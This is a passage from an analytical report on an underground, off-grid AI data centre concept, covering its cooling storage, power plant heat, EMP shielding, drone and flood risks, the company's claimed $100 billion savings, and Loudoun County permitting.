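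Halloran and colleagues studied the first method in northern Virginia, with water drawn from a cold well at 30°C and returned to a hot well at 40°C. They found that a 12-hour store captured nearly all the savings to the grid. At 1,000 MW, that is 12 gigawatt-hours of heat. About 2 million cubic metres of rock could hold this heat by warming 10°C, equivalent to a layer 16 metres thick under the whole 30-acre plot.

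At the modelled pressures, pumping the water would take about 30 MW, compared with the 157 MW the chillers would have used, so an off-grid site could run with about 50 fewer 2.5 MW engines. The benefit may be smaller in practice because the model leaves out any loss of chiller or cooler efficiency from recharging the store, a simplification that Halloran and colleagues acknowledge.

Moving heat into and out of the ground quickly is harder than finding room to store it. A borehole typically exchanges about 50 watts per metre of depth. To absorb 1,000 MW, the site would need 100,000 holes, each 200 metres deep, or one for every 1.2 square metres of the plot. Absorbing a tenth of that load would still take 10,000 holes.

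Porous rock avoids this problem because water flows through it and reaches a much larger area. *Data Centers and Subsurface Thermal Energy Storage*, a study by several American laboratories, found that all the reservoir systems it examined could work for at least 20 years. They made economic sense only in a shallow, thick and permeable layer whose water nobody drinks. The tight siltstone around Ashburn and Manassas is a poor match. The sands of the Coastal Plain are more promising, but they lie further east, and some of them supply drinking water.

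In models, underground thermal storage makes cooling much less expensive where the geology is suitable. *Techno-Economic Performance of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage* (2025) estimates that cooling costs $5 per megawatt-hour with an underground store and $15 with only chillers and dry coolers. *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (Bersine, 2026) reports that a team led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies calculated a 70% cut in the annual electricity bill for cooling a much larger site in Virginia, worth about $20 million per gigawatt. The American government has begun a three-year project to develop commercial-scale demonstration sites, but these may not be ready when the first Renaissance owners have to choose their cooling equipment.

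### The power plant's own heat

Everything so far leaves out the heat from generating electricity. If fuel supplies all of a site's power, nearly all of the fuel's energy eventually leaves as heat, partly from the generators and partly from the computers. The table uses typical efficiencies to estimate both for the reference site.

| Power source on the site | Heat from generation (MW) | Total with the data centre (MW) |
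|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Little beyond the sunlight they absorb | 1,200 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 1,050 | 2,250 |
| Hydrogen fuel cells | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Gas engines | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Small reactors | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Deep geothermal | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Much of the heat from gas engines leaves in the exhaust, which needs stacks but no coolers. The rest comes from the engine blocks and oil, which run hot enough for compact radiators to cool them. A combined-cycle plant also has to condense its steam, and using air to do this makes the plant less efficient in summer.

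Some of this heat could help run the cooling. Energy Concepts' module includes an absorption chiller, which uses heat in place of most of the electricity an ordinary chiller needs. A simple absorption chiller produces about 0.7 MW of cooling from each megawatt of heat. The operator could switch off electric chillers on hot days, but the coolers would have to release about 2.4 MW for every megawatt taken from the computers.

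Reactors would be the hardest power source to cool on a 30-acre site. They have no exhaust, so nearly all of their 2,400 MW of waste heat would have to pass through coolers. With the same fans and spacing as before, the reactors and the data centre together would need about 33 acres of dry coolers, more than the whole plot.

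## Protection against pulses, drones and storms

An underground data centre needs coolers, pipes and exhausts, which are its hardest parts to protect. Soil and concrete shelter computers well from wind and explosions, but less well from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). Yet The Renaissance System's boldest claim about protection concerns EMPs.

### How a pulse reaches the computers

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, and the sudden current radiates a pulse to every place in line of sight of the explosion. For an explosion at height *h*, that area extends along the ground to a distance of

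*R* × arccos(*R* ÷ (*R* + *h*)),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. At a height of 400 km the distance is about 2,200 km, so one explosion over Kansas would reach most of the United States.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) divides the pulse into three phases. The first, E1, rises within nanoseconds and lasts about a microsecond. Designers commonly assume a peak of 50,000 volts per metre. E1 reaches equipment mainly through metal cables, which act as antennas, and a long power line can pick up between 100,000 and 5 million volts. E2 follows, lasts up to a second and behaves much like lightning. Protection against E1 usually covers E2 too.

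E3 lasts several minutes. Its field is weak, but it drives a nearly steady current through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. In the southern United States the field could reach 85 volts per kilometre. That adds up to 8,500 volts along a 100 km line, but only about 30 volts across the 348-metre reference site. Doing without the grid is therefore an advantage, though a long private line from a distant power plant would reduce it.

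### What soil and steel can stop

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB):

shielding = 20 × log₁₀(field outside ÷ field inside).

Every 20 dB of shielding reduces the field tenfold, so 80 dB reduces it 10,000-fold, from 50,000 volts per metre to 5. A 30 dB shield reduces it about 32-fold, to nearly 1,600 volts per metre.

Soil provides useful shielding, but less than 80 dB. In moist soil with a conductivity of 0.01 siemens per metre, a radio wave at 1 megahertz (MHz) falls to 37% of its strength every 5 metres, so 3 metres absorb about 5 dB. Reflection at the surface weakens the electric field by roughly another 17 dB. The total of 22 dB fits the guidelines' estimate that running a cable into a building below ground reduces what it picks up by more than a factor of ten. Dry sand shields less. A windowless concrete building adds about 10 dB, so a buried concrete roof might reach 30 dB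 if nothing passed through it.

But a great deal has to pass through it, and a single unprotected cable can carry a surge past any thickness of soil. Greater depth would not solve this. A nuclear explosion at ground level also produces low-frequency fields that can reach a kilometre or more into the earth, so extra depth gives little protection against them.

The US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), better known as MIL-STD-188-125-1, requires a continuous conductive shield around essential equipment and a protective device at every point of entry. A single shield around a two-level Renaissance site, 12 metres high, would have a surface of about 260,000 square metres. The guidelines suggest steel 3 to 6 mm thick, and even at 3 mm the shield would weigh about 6,100 tonnes. Joining sheets of 1.5 by 3 metres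 would take some 260 km of continuous welds. Shielding each hall separately would take more steel, but crews could find and repair leaks more easily.

Pipes are a problem because they are holes in the shield. A metal pipe blocks waves that are too long to fit inside it. If the pipe holds air and is *d* metres wide, the lowest frequency that can travel through it is about

150 ÷ *d* MHz.

A pipe 10 cm wide blocks everything below 1,500 MHz, the minimum in the military standard, if it is also several times longer than it is wide. The reference site's cooling pipes are 1.1 metres across, so they would let through anything above about 136 MHz, well within the range of E1. A metal grid could divide each pipe into narrow channels. However, water slows radio waves about ninefold and lowers the limit in proportion, so the channels might have to be only a centimetre wide. Designers can also extend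 the metal walls of the pipework inside the building as a second shield. The reference site would have 20 of these pipes, including the returns, while the standard recommends fewer than 20 pipe openings for the whole building.

Every entrance needs two shielded doors with a shielded passage or vestibule between them, and an interlock to keep at least one door shut except in an evacuation. The 16 escape stairwells would therefore need 32 doors. The freight entrance would be harder to protect, because four to six racks would be replaced every working day. A simple hatch would often be open, so this entrance would need a double set of doors too. Data lines are easier to protect, because glass fibre does not conduct a surge and data centres already use it.

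The coolers have to stay outside the shield, so the motors, controls and cables of the reference site's 610 fans would need surge protection or their own shielded housings. The military standard also requires a hardened source of electricity, so the generators need protection too. Putting them inside the shield would mean covering their large air intakes and exhausts with metal honeycomb, which slows the air.

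### The four levels

The guidelines set four levels of protection, according to how long an outage the owner can accept.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Protected power or fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days | Lightning surge protectors, unplugged spares | One week |
| 2 | Hours | EMP-rated surge protectors, fibre or shielded cables | One week |
| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 dB of shielding, international civilian standards | 30 days |
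| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding, MIL-STD-188-125-1 | At least 30 days, plus a second source |

Level 3 is a sensible goal for a commercial data centre. In the guidelines' model, a 100-kiloton explosion 400 km above the central United States damaged or disrupted equipment on unshielded 100-foot network cables across 70% of the country. With 20 dB of shielding, the affected area fell to 8%, and with 30 dB it fell to zero. Few owners need Level 4, which exists mainly for presidential communications and strategic military missions.

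Shielding is a fairly small part of a site's cost. The guidelines put Level 3 at far less than 1% of the whole system's cost for many sites, and Level 4 at 1% to 5% if the owner plans it from the start. At $38 million per megawatt, the rate in Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, Level 4 would add between $380 million and $1.9 billion to a 1,000 MW site.

Fuel may be harder for an off-grid site. Thirty days' supply for an efficient gas plant at the reference site would take up about 255,000 cubic metres as a liquid, which would fill roughly one and a half typical gas tanker ships. The owner could reduce this volume by running only the most important computers. A reactor would easily meet the thirty-day requirement, since its fuel lasts a year or more.

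### Level 3 and better than military

Salivio reports that Renaissance provides "level 3 EMP protection" and exceeds military standards by a factor of three to ten. These two claims do not match on the guidelines' scale, where the military standard belongs to Level 4. The minimum shielding for Level 3 is 50 dB lower, which would let in a field more than 300 times as strong. A building that exceeded the military standard would also meet Level 3's shielding requirement, but its designer would have no reason to advertise the lower level.

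If the factor refers to field strength, it converts to

20 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 9.5 dB and 20 × log₁₀(10) = 20 dB,

so the design would need about 90 to 100 dB of shielding. That is physically possible. The guidelines show a container with 120 dB, but a container is much easier to seal than 30 acres of data centre. If the factor refers to power instead, it is worth only 5 to 10 dB.

The company may be using another scale. Civilian tests of electronic equipment also have numbered levels, and level 3 in one common test means bursts of 2,000 volts on the power leads. A device can pass that test in a building with no shielding. "Level 3" might also come from the rating system that the company plans to introduce. The factor of three to ten could describe the strength of the pulse the design should withstand. Some Chinese and Russian authorities have described weapons that produce 100,000 to 200,000 volts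 per metre, two to four times the usual design value. The level and the factor most likely come from different scales, but the company would have to name them to confirm this.

Engineers could test the claim by putting a transmitter outside the finished shield and a receiver inside, then measuring the loss across the whole frequency range with every door, pipe and cable in place. To support a factor of ten, the loss would have to exceed the standard's requirement by 20 dB at every frequency. Engineers would also inject pulses into the cables. For the fastest pulse, the standard specifies 5,000 amperes on an incoming power line and allows no more than 10 amperes inside. Longer pulses of 250 and 1,000 amperes imitate E2 and E3. Finally, engineers would repeat such tests with the computers running, because the equipment inside can crash even when the shield meets its limits.

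The company would also have to say which edition of the standard it means. One catalogue lists the US Military's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) as the current version, while EverySpec's *MIL-STD-188/125* lists the 1998 text and a 2005 notice as active. The 2021 edition calls for periodic retesting over the life of the site because doors wear and seams corrode. The company could build and test one shielded module long before anyone paid for 1,000 MW.

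### Drones in the Gulf

Drones have already put large data centres out of action. On 1 March 2026, as Iran attacked targets in the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, began to report outages in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. About 60 of Amazon's services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly struck two data centres in the Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain, as Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the outages spread to banking and payments.

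The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage at some sites, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. It expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain services again. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that Amazon did not confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged.

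Burial would probably have saved the computers from those direct hits. Many long-range attack drones carry around 50 kg of explosive. A rule of thumb for a charge of *W* kilograms on the surface of the ground gives a crater 0.8 × *W*^(1/3) metres wide, which here is

0.8 × 50^(1/3) ≈ 2.9 metres.

Such craters are much shallower than they are wide, so 3 metres of soil over a metre of concrete should be enough. A ballistic missile with half a tonne of explosive is a greater danger, because it can bury itself before it explodes.

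Surface equipment would still be exposed. Eleven acres of fans are easy to find but hard to destroy completely. If a drone wrecked a dozen of the 610, the site would lose 2% of its cooling and could turn down a few computers. An attacker could do more harm by hitting equipment that the whole site depends on, such as the switchgear, the gas connection, the main cooling pipes and the fibre entry points. The owner could protect these with thick walls, or build duplicates at opposite ends of the plot.

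If all the fans stopped but the pumps kept running, the water in the cooling loop would keep absorbing heat. A loop holding 33,000 cubic metres, four times as much water as Microsoft's loop was first filled with, would warm by 10°C in about 19 minutes at full load. Operators could save their work and shut down in that time, but they would have only seconds if the pumps stopped.

The stored fuel is both a target and a danger to the halls. The two-day reserve would hold 15 million litres of diesel. A burning tank could fill the air intakes with smoke, and spilled fuel and heavy vapour flow downhill towards ramps and shafts. The tanks would need walls around them and would have to stand well away from any opening. Firefighting water would also run down into a buried hall, and crews would have to pump it out.

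Virginia is much less likely than the Gulf to face long-range military drones. A saboteur's small commercial drone could carry only a few kilograms of explosive. The obvious targets would be transformers and coolers, which are in the open at a Renaissance site, as they are at an ordinary data centre. Burial is therefore more useful in a war zone than in any of the five states on the company's list.

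### Wind above, water below

The company also says its design addresses vulnerability to severe weather, which is largely right for wind. A tornado can tear the roof off a warehouse-like building and let rain onto the servers, but it cannot do that to a hall under 3 metres of soil. An off-grid site also keeps its power when falling trees bring down the public lines. The coolers remain exposed, since large hail can flatten their thin metal fins and flying debris can break their fans.

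Flooding is a bigger risk underground, because water runs into a buried building and does not run out again. Suppose that a flash flood stands 0.3 metres deep at the top of an open ramp 6 metres wide. The usual formula for water flowing over a broad edge gives

1.7 × 6 × 0.3^1.5 ≈ 1.7 cubic metres per second,

or about 6,000 cubic metres in an hour. Over the whole lower floor this would be only 5 cm deep, but in a single one-acre compartment it would be 1.5 metres. Lifting that flow 15 metres takes about 250 kW of useful pumping power, a trivial amount for a 1,200 MW site. The pumps, however, have to work during the storm, when other things are failing.

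In 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded basement fuel pumps in lower Manhattan, and at one building staff and customers carried diesel up the stairs to keep a data centre's generators running. A Renaissance data centre could avoid most of the flood risk if it were built on high ground, with watertight doors and every entrance well above the expected flood level, though the raised entrances would be more visible on the lawn.

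The worst flood could come from the cooling system. Each of the ten supply pipes carries nearly 2.9 cubic metres of water a second, more than the flooded ramp would. If one broke on the lower level, water from the pipes and coolers above would drain into the hall by gravity. Automatic valves could limit the spill, and keeping the large pipes in a separate gallery with drains would protect the racks.

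### One large site or several small ones

Putting 1,000 MW in one place makes it worth protecting, but also means that one disaster can stop everything. Suppose that any site has a 1% chance in a year of a disaster that puts it out of action. One 1,000 MW site then has a 1% chance of losing all its capacity. With ten independent sites of 100 MW, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%,

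but the chance of losing three or more is only about 0.01%. The average loss is the same in both cases. Spreading the work replaces a rare total failure with more frequent small ones, which customers can survive if they keep copies elsewhere.

The sites have to be far enough apart for their risks to be independent. Amazon's region in the Emirates consists of separate groups of data centres so that one can fail without the others, yet the March outages affected two of these groups at once. Distance gives little protection against a high-altitude pulse, which could reach sites in Virginia and New Mexico at the same moment, so each site needs its own shielding. The ten smaller sites would also need more guards, entrances and spare generators in total than the single large one.

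Training an AI model is hard to split between sites because the chips keep exchanging results. A signal takes about 1.7 microseconds to cross the reference site in optical fibre, but half a millisecond to reach a site 100 km away. Developers can work around this delay, as Google did when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. An interrupted training run can restart from its last saved copy if that copy is stored elsewhere. A bank's payments cannot stop during repairs, so its payment system would need a second site however deep the first one was.

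## The claim of $100 billion in savings

The Renaissance System estimates savings of more than $100 billion over 30 years, based on the Virginia market. Salivio does not report whether the figure covers one site or many, or what kind of data centre the company used for comparison.

The claimed savings are as large as the budget of an entire AI campus. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) describes a plan for a $100 billion campus in Kentucky, paired with 4,600 MW of dedicated generation.

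### One site or many

For a single 1,000 MW site, $100 billion over 30 years is an average of $3.3 billion a year. The reference site would use about 315 terawatt-hours of electricity in that time. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, all of it would cost

315,000,000 MWh × $80 ≈ $25 billion.

The claimed saving is therefore about four times the whole power bill. The price of $80 per megawatt-hour, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, is close to the 8.34 cents in Epoch AI's model of the cost of owning a 1,000 MW data centre. That model weights industrial prices towards the states with the most data centre projects. The research firm Bernstein tests a much higher price of 15 cents, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's October estimates. At 15 cents the bill would be $47 billion, still less than half of the claimed saving.

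Even sellers of data centres, who tend to be optimistic about efficiency, promise much smaller savings. Applied Digital, a data centre developer, advertises savings of $1.8 to $2.7 billion over 30 years for a 100 MW site, or $18 to $27 billion for ten times the capacity. In its best case, PUE falls from 1.58 to 1.18 and the price of electricity falls from 9 cents to 4.

Savings in the distant future are also worth less than money today, because an investor could put today's money to work in the meantime. The formula for total cost of ownership in *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) allows for this by dividing the running costs of year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. With a rate of 8%, an equal saving every year for 30 years is worth

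$3.33 billion × (1 − 1.08^−30) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $37.5 billion

today. Salivio does not report whether the company discounted its estimate.

If the $100 billion covers many sites, each has to save much less. With ten sites of 1,000 MW, each would save $10 billion, or $333 million a year, which is about $32 for every megawatt-hour it uses. The discounted saving would be $3.75 billion per site. "Based on the Virginia market" could equally mean many sites or one site at Virginia prices. Ten sites would be a huge business for a company founded in 2026. They would draw 12,000 MW, while Bernstein expects the whole country to add about 18,000 MW of data centre capacity in 2026.

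### Thirty years of a conventional site

Two recent estimates of the capital cost nearly agree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion for 1,000 MW of server power, including $30 billion for computers and networking. In October, Bernstein estimated $39.5 billion per 1,000 MW of total load for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Bernstein assumes a PUE of 1.15, so 1,000 MW of computing would cost about $45 billion, including $31 billion for the computers.

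The table below uses Bernstein's capital costs, scaled in this way. For staff, maintenance and taxes, it uses the midpoints in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), which compares data centres on the ground with ones in orbit. Van Berkel's capital costs are less reliable, because computers make up only 35% to 40% of the total, compared with about two thirds in the source van Berkel cites, Epoch AI.

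The land estimate assumes 270 acres, the size of the Childress campus, at $3 million an acre. That price is high, but buyers do pay it near Ashburn. The figures also assume that the owner replaces the computers every six years and the electrical and cooling plant once, and pays 0.2% of the site's value each year for insurance. They leave out inflation and the cost of borrowing.

| Cost | Basis | 30 years ($ billion) | Likely effect of burial |
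|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 270 acres | 0.8 | Lower |
| Buildings | Built once | 4.4 | Higher |
| Electrical and cooling plant | $9.4 billion, bought twice | 18.9 | Slightly higher |
| Computers and networking | $30.8 billion, bought five times | 154.1 | None |
| Electricity | 315 TWh at $80 per MWh | 25.2 | Almost none |
| Staff | $150 million a year | 4.5 | None or slightly higher |
| Maintenance | $100 million a year | 3.0 | Higher |
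| Taxes | $75 million a year | 2.3 | Unclear |
| Insurance | $90 million a year | 2.7 | Unclear |
| Total | | 215.9 | |

Everything except the computers costs about $62 billion over 30 years. Even if Renaissance made the land, buildings, power, cooling and staff free for that whole period, it would save about $38 billion less than the company claims. A single site could save $100 billion only by spending much less on computers, and chips cost the same underground as above ground.

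Including the cost of capital narrows the gap. Epoch AI counts about 13% of a data centre facility's capital cost as a yearly expense, to cover depreciation and the return that investors expect. On that basis, the total without computers would be about $95 billion, still short of the claim. The total would pass $100 billion if electricity also cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but to save that much, Renaissance would have to provide everything in the total for free.

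Computers make up most of the total because owners replace them so often. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave write off their servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, according to 东方财富网. The total cost in Epoch AI's model, including the cost of capital, is $8.5 billion a year, or $255 billion over 30 years. The annual figure rises to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

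Computer prices also change by more than the entire cost of the land and buildings. In June, Bernstein estimated that a Vera Rubin data centre would cost $47.3 billion per 1,000 MW of total load, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* By October the estimate had fallen by nearly $8 billion, mainly because Bernstein lowered its assumptions about memory and storage.

### The price of the hole

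No completed site of this size provides a price for burial, so the next table applies broad unit prices for heavy construction to the 15-metre pit calculated earlier. These prices are assumptions, and a contractor would need borehole results before giving a quote.

| Work | Quantity | Assumed unit price | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging and hauling | 1.8 million m³ | $50–150 | 90–270 |
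| Pit walls, 20 m deep | 28,000 m² | $1,500–3,000 | 40–80 |
| Concrete for roof, floor and base | 364,000 m³ | $800–1,500 | 290–550 |
| Waterproofing and drainage | 264,000 m² | $150–400 | 40–110 |
| Ventilation, smoke shafts and stairs | 243,000 m² of floor | $500–1,500 | 120–360 |
| Total | | | 580–1,370 |

Columns, ramps and anchors would add to this, and underground projects often run over budget. A more cautious method is to price the whole pit like an American metro station, at perhaps $3,000 per cubic metre. That gives about $5.5 billion, though a station's price includes escalators, platforms and the extra cost of digging under a busy street.

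Building in Virginia is expensive at the moment. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that the concentration of projects in Virginia and Texas is straining local suppliers and pushing up construction costs.

Even $5.5 billion is less than 3% of the conventional site's cost over 30 years. Burial makes the building expensive, but the building is a small part of a data centre's cost, so a cheaper building could not save much either. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* attributes only 9% of the construction cost of a liquid-cooled data centre in the United States to the shell and architectural work, and 81% to mechanical and electrical equipment. Its American prices range from $9.5 to $13.3 per watt before a premium of 7% to 10% for liquid cooling, so the shell of a 1,000 MW site would cost roughly $1 billion.

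### The price of private power

An off-grid site pays for its own power plant instead of paying a utility. A combined-cycle plant for the reference site would have five 400 MW blocks, two of them spare. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, the plant would cost $5 billion, including $2 billion for the spares. The fleet of 530 gas engines would cost about $2.4 billion at $1,800 per kilowatt, including only $0.2 billion for spares, but it would burn a third more fuel.

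The combined-cycle plant uses 184 billion Btu of gas a day. With gas at $4 per million Btu, the fuel costs

184,000 × $4 × 365 ≈ $269 million a year,

or about $8 billion over 30 years. At $7.70, the price in one of the Colorado examples discussed below, it would cost $15.5 billion. If maintenance adds $100 million a year, the 30-year total is $16 to $24 billion, compared with $25 billion for grid power at $80 per megawatt-hour.

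This seems to leave a saving of up to $9 billion, but the power plant has to be paid for before it earns anything. Financing $5 billion at 8% over 30 years adds $8 billion, which nearly cancels that saving. The plant does replace some equipment that an ordinary site would have to buy. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data centre's capital cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports earlier Bernstein estimates. Six per cent of $45 billion is $2.7 billion. However, The Information reports that the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova has been raising its prices while customers wait for deliveries.

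The best comparison of grid and off-grid power comes from Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They modelled AI data centres across the continental United States, and compared solar panels with batteries, gas turbines with diesel backup, and the grid as power sources for each. Each off-grid system had to meet the full load in 99% of hours. The grid was usually cheapest on the cost of energy alone. Gas power cost much less from larger plants. In eastern Colorado, it fell from $0.25–0.30 per kilowatt-hour at 10 to 20 MW towards grid prices for the largest plants.

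Solar power costs much more. At a site in the Permian Basin of West Texas, the cheapest design supplied electricity at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. It avoided some losses by sending direct current from the panels and batteries to the computers without converting it to alternating current. At that price, power for the reference site would cost about $2 billion a year more than grid power at 8 cents, or $60 billion more over 30 years. Northern Virginia has less sun than West Texas, so the extra cost there would probably be larger.

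The longest run of cloudy days drives the cost of solar power, because the batteries have to last through it. Newkirk and colleagues compare two sites with almost the same annual sunshine, a dry one in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California. Power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California site.

This may help explain why the company expects higher savings further west. McKinsey attributes regional differences in data centre costs to electricity prices and cooling needs. Grid power in Houston costs only 5.5 cents in Newkirk and colleagues' model, so leaving the grid there would save less than in a state with higher prices. Solar power is cheapest in a belt from southern California to New Mexico. Higher savings further west would therefore make sense if Renaissance ran on solar power, though cheaper land or drier ground could also explain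 them.

### Smaller savings

A compact site saves money on land. Fortune (2026) reports that AI data centres can spread over hundreds or thousands of acres. Using 30 acres instead of 270 would save $0.7 billion at $3 million an acre, if the power plant and coolers also fit on the 30 acres. The saving would be smaller in rural Texas or New Mexico, where land is far cheaper.

A buried concrete structure could also outlast a warehouse. If it lasts 60 years and conventional buildings last 30, half of its useful life remains after 30 years. That half would be worth about $2.2 billion if the structure replaces $4.4 billion of conventional buildings, but discounted at 8%, it is worth only about $0.2 billion today. The structure also has to remain useful. JLL's *Building data centers beyond the first term lease* (2026) says that today's design choices will determine whether a data centre can adapt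 to future hardware, cooling and energy needs.

Insurers might charge less because soil protects the computers from wind and explosions. Halving the premium assumed in the table would save about $1.4 billion over 30 years. But the computers make up most of the insured value, and an insurer would also consider how a flood or a battery fire might spread through a closed building. No insurer has publicly priced a site like this.

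At a PUE of 1.2, the electricity that does not reach the computers costs $4.2 billion, so efficiency could save at most that much. No real site could save all of it, because pumps and fans need power wherever they are.

Taxes might also fall. The London School of Economics (LSE) reports that Virginia has introduced a data centre charge of "1.1% per kilowatt hour", but the unit is unclear. Over 30 years, the reference site would pay $3.5 billion if this means 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than $0.3 billion if it means 1.1% of the bill. An off-grid site might avoid the charge, depending on whether the law covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself.

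The most generous figures for these items add up to about $12 billion before discounting. That would more than cover the cost of the hole, but it is less than an eighth of the company's figure.

### Opening a year earlier

Time is worth far more than land. The grid connection that a conventional site waits for can take longer than the construction, and its chips earn nothing until the power arrives. Newkirk and colleagues value that lost time at $2.40 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, a market rental price. Their facility with 100,000 chips needs about 131 MW of power capacity, so 1,200 MW would support about 916,000 chips. A year of their time is worth

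916,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $19 billion.

At the $1 and $4 prices that the study also tests, the figure would be $8 billion or $32 billion. Estimates based on short-term rents can be higher still. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $4.5 million per rack of 72 chips, plus $190,000 a year to run it. It estimates that rent at current on-demand prices pays this back in about a year, which for 7,000 racks would mean roughly $33 billion a year. But on-demand prices are the highest, and a 1,000 MW site would probably rely on long contracts at lower prices.

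A developer can delay buying chips until there is power for them, so it would not lose the whole $19 billion. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost, $8.5 billion, makes opening a year earlier worth about $11 billion. This assumes that the developer rents out every chip and that rents do not fall while a great deal of other capacity opens.

Even so, opening sooner is the best argument for large savings. In one example, Newkirk and colleagues compare a five-year wait for the grid with a two-year build for solar panels and batteries. The three extra years of operation would be worth $58 billion at the reference site before costs, or about $32 billion after them. When they counted the value of time this way, direct-current solar systems were the cheapest option in 85% of the locations studied, or in about 55% if gas plants could open in three years instead of four.

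But the advantage comes from not relying on the grid, and a surface site can do that too, as Colossus 2 did. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total power at the large sites it tracked in 2025. The Information also lists delays in installing liquid cooling and getting the chips to work, which an underground site would face too.

Two years of digging could easily make a Renaissance site slower to open, because builders cannot install computers in a part of the site until they have dug it out and roofed it. A one-year delay would lose about $11 billion, eight times the table's upper estimate for the underground works. A buried site would need to get its permit at least a year sooner to make up for that. Total cost of ownership also does not usually include the gain from opening early, because rent the owner never receives is lost income,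 not a cost.

### When the figure could be right

The claim could still be correct under assumptions that the company has not published. One is a steep rise in electricity prices. If grid power started at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and rose by 5% a year, the reference site's bill over 30 years would be

10.5 billion kWh × $0.15 × 66.4 ≈ $105 billion,

where 66.4 is the sum of 30 annual payments that start at 1 and grow by 5%. A forecast of this kind could produce the company's number for a single site, but it would have to treat Renaissance's own power as nearly free.

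Replacing the computers every seven years instead of every four would also save about $99 billion over 30 years, at $30.8 billion per generation. Clean, steady air underground might reduce breakdowns, but owners mostly replace AI chips because newer ones do more work for the same power. Owners who wanted to keep old chips longer could do so just as well on the surface.

The company might also have counted lost rent as a cost. If the rent is $19 billion a year, a single Renaissance site would have to open a little more than five years before its rival to save $100 billion. The rival would have to be a surface data centre in a very long queue for a grid connection, since one with its own generators would probably open before the Renaissance site.

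The claim needs the least extreme assumptions if it covers many sites. At the generous estimate of $12 billion in smaller savings per site, about nine sites would save $100 billion before subtracting the cost of burial, as long as their private power cost no more than grid power. The company would then need customers for some 9,000 MW of computing.

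## Permits in Virginia, and whether going underground eases them

A Renaissance site would need its permits a year sooner than a surface data centre to make up for the extra year of digging, and permits are hard to get in Virginia. The state has more than 680 data centres in operation or planned, according to The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026), and many residents don't want any more.

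### Opposition in two counties

Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, has 245 data centres built or under construction, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site that cites Datacenter Dynamics. For 25 years, developers could build them "by right" wherever the zoning allowed offices, which meant that county staff approved any plan that met the written rules, without a vote by elected officials.

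In March 2025 Loudoun County's elected board of supervisors voted seven to two to end by-right use for data centres (McGuireWoods, *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, 2025). A new data centre now needs a special exception, with public hearings before the planning commission and the board. In November 2026 the board stopped accepting new applications for data centres and electrical substations for twelve months. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) linked the vote to a growing backlash across Northern Virginia. The pause runs from 15 September 2026, and ServerNews reports that the county will need several months after it ends to work through the backlog.

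A court might overturn the pause. Under Dillon's Rule, Virginia's local governments have only the powers the state grants them. In July the county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the board that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, such as a water shortage, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). The board also has a financial reason to be careful, because data centres should provide $1.3 billion in the county's 2027 budget, or 40% of its revenue.

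Loudoun County is rewriting its standards for noise, building heights, battery storage and on-site power generation. It should finish in 2027, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. Until then, developers can't design an off-grid site there with confidence, because the rules for its power plant may change.

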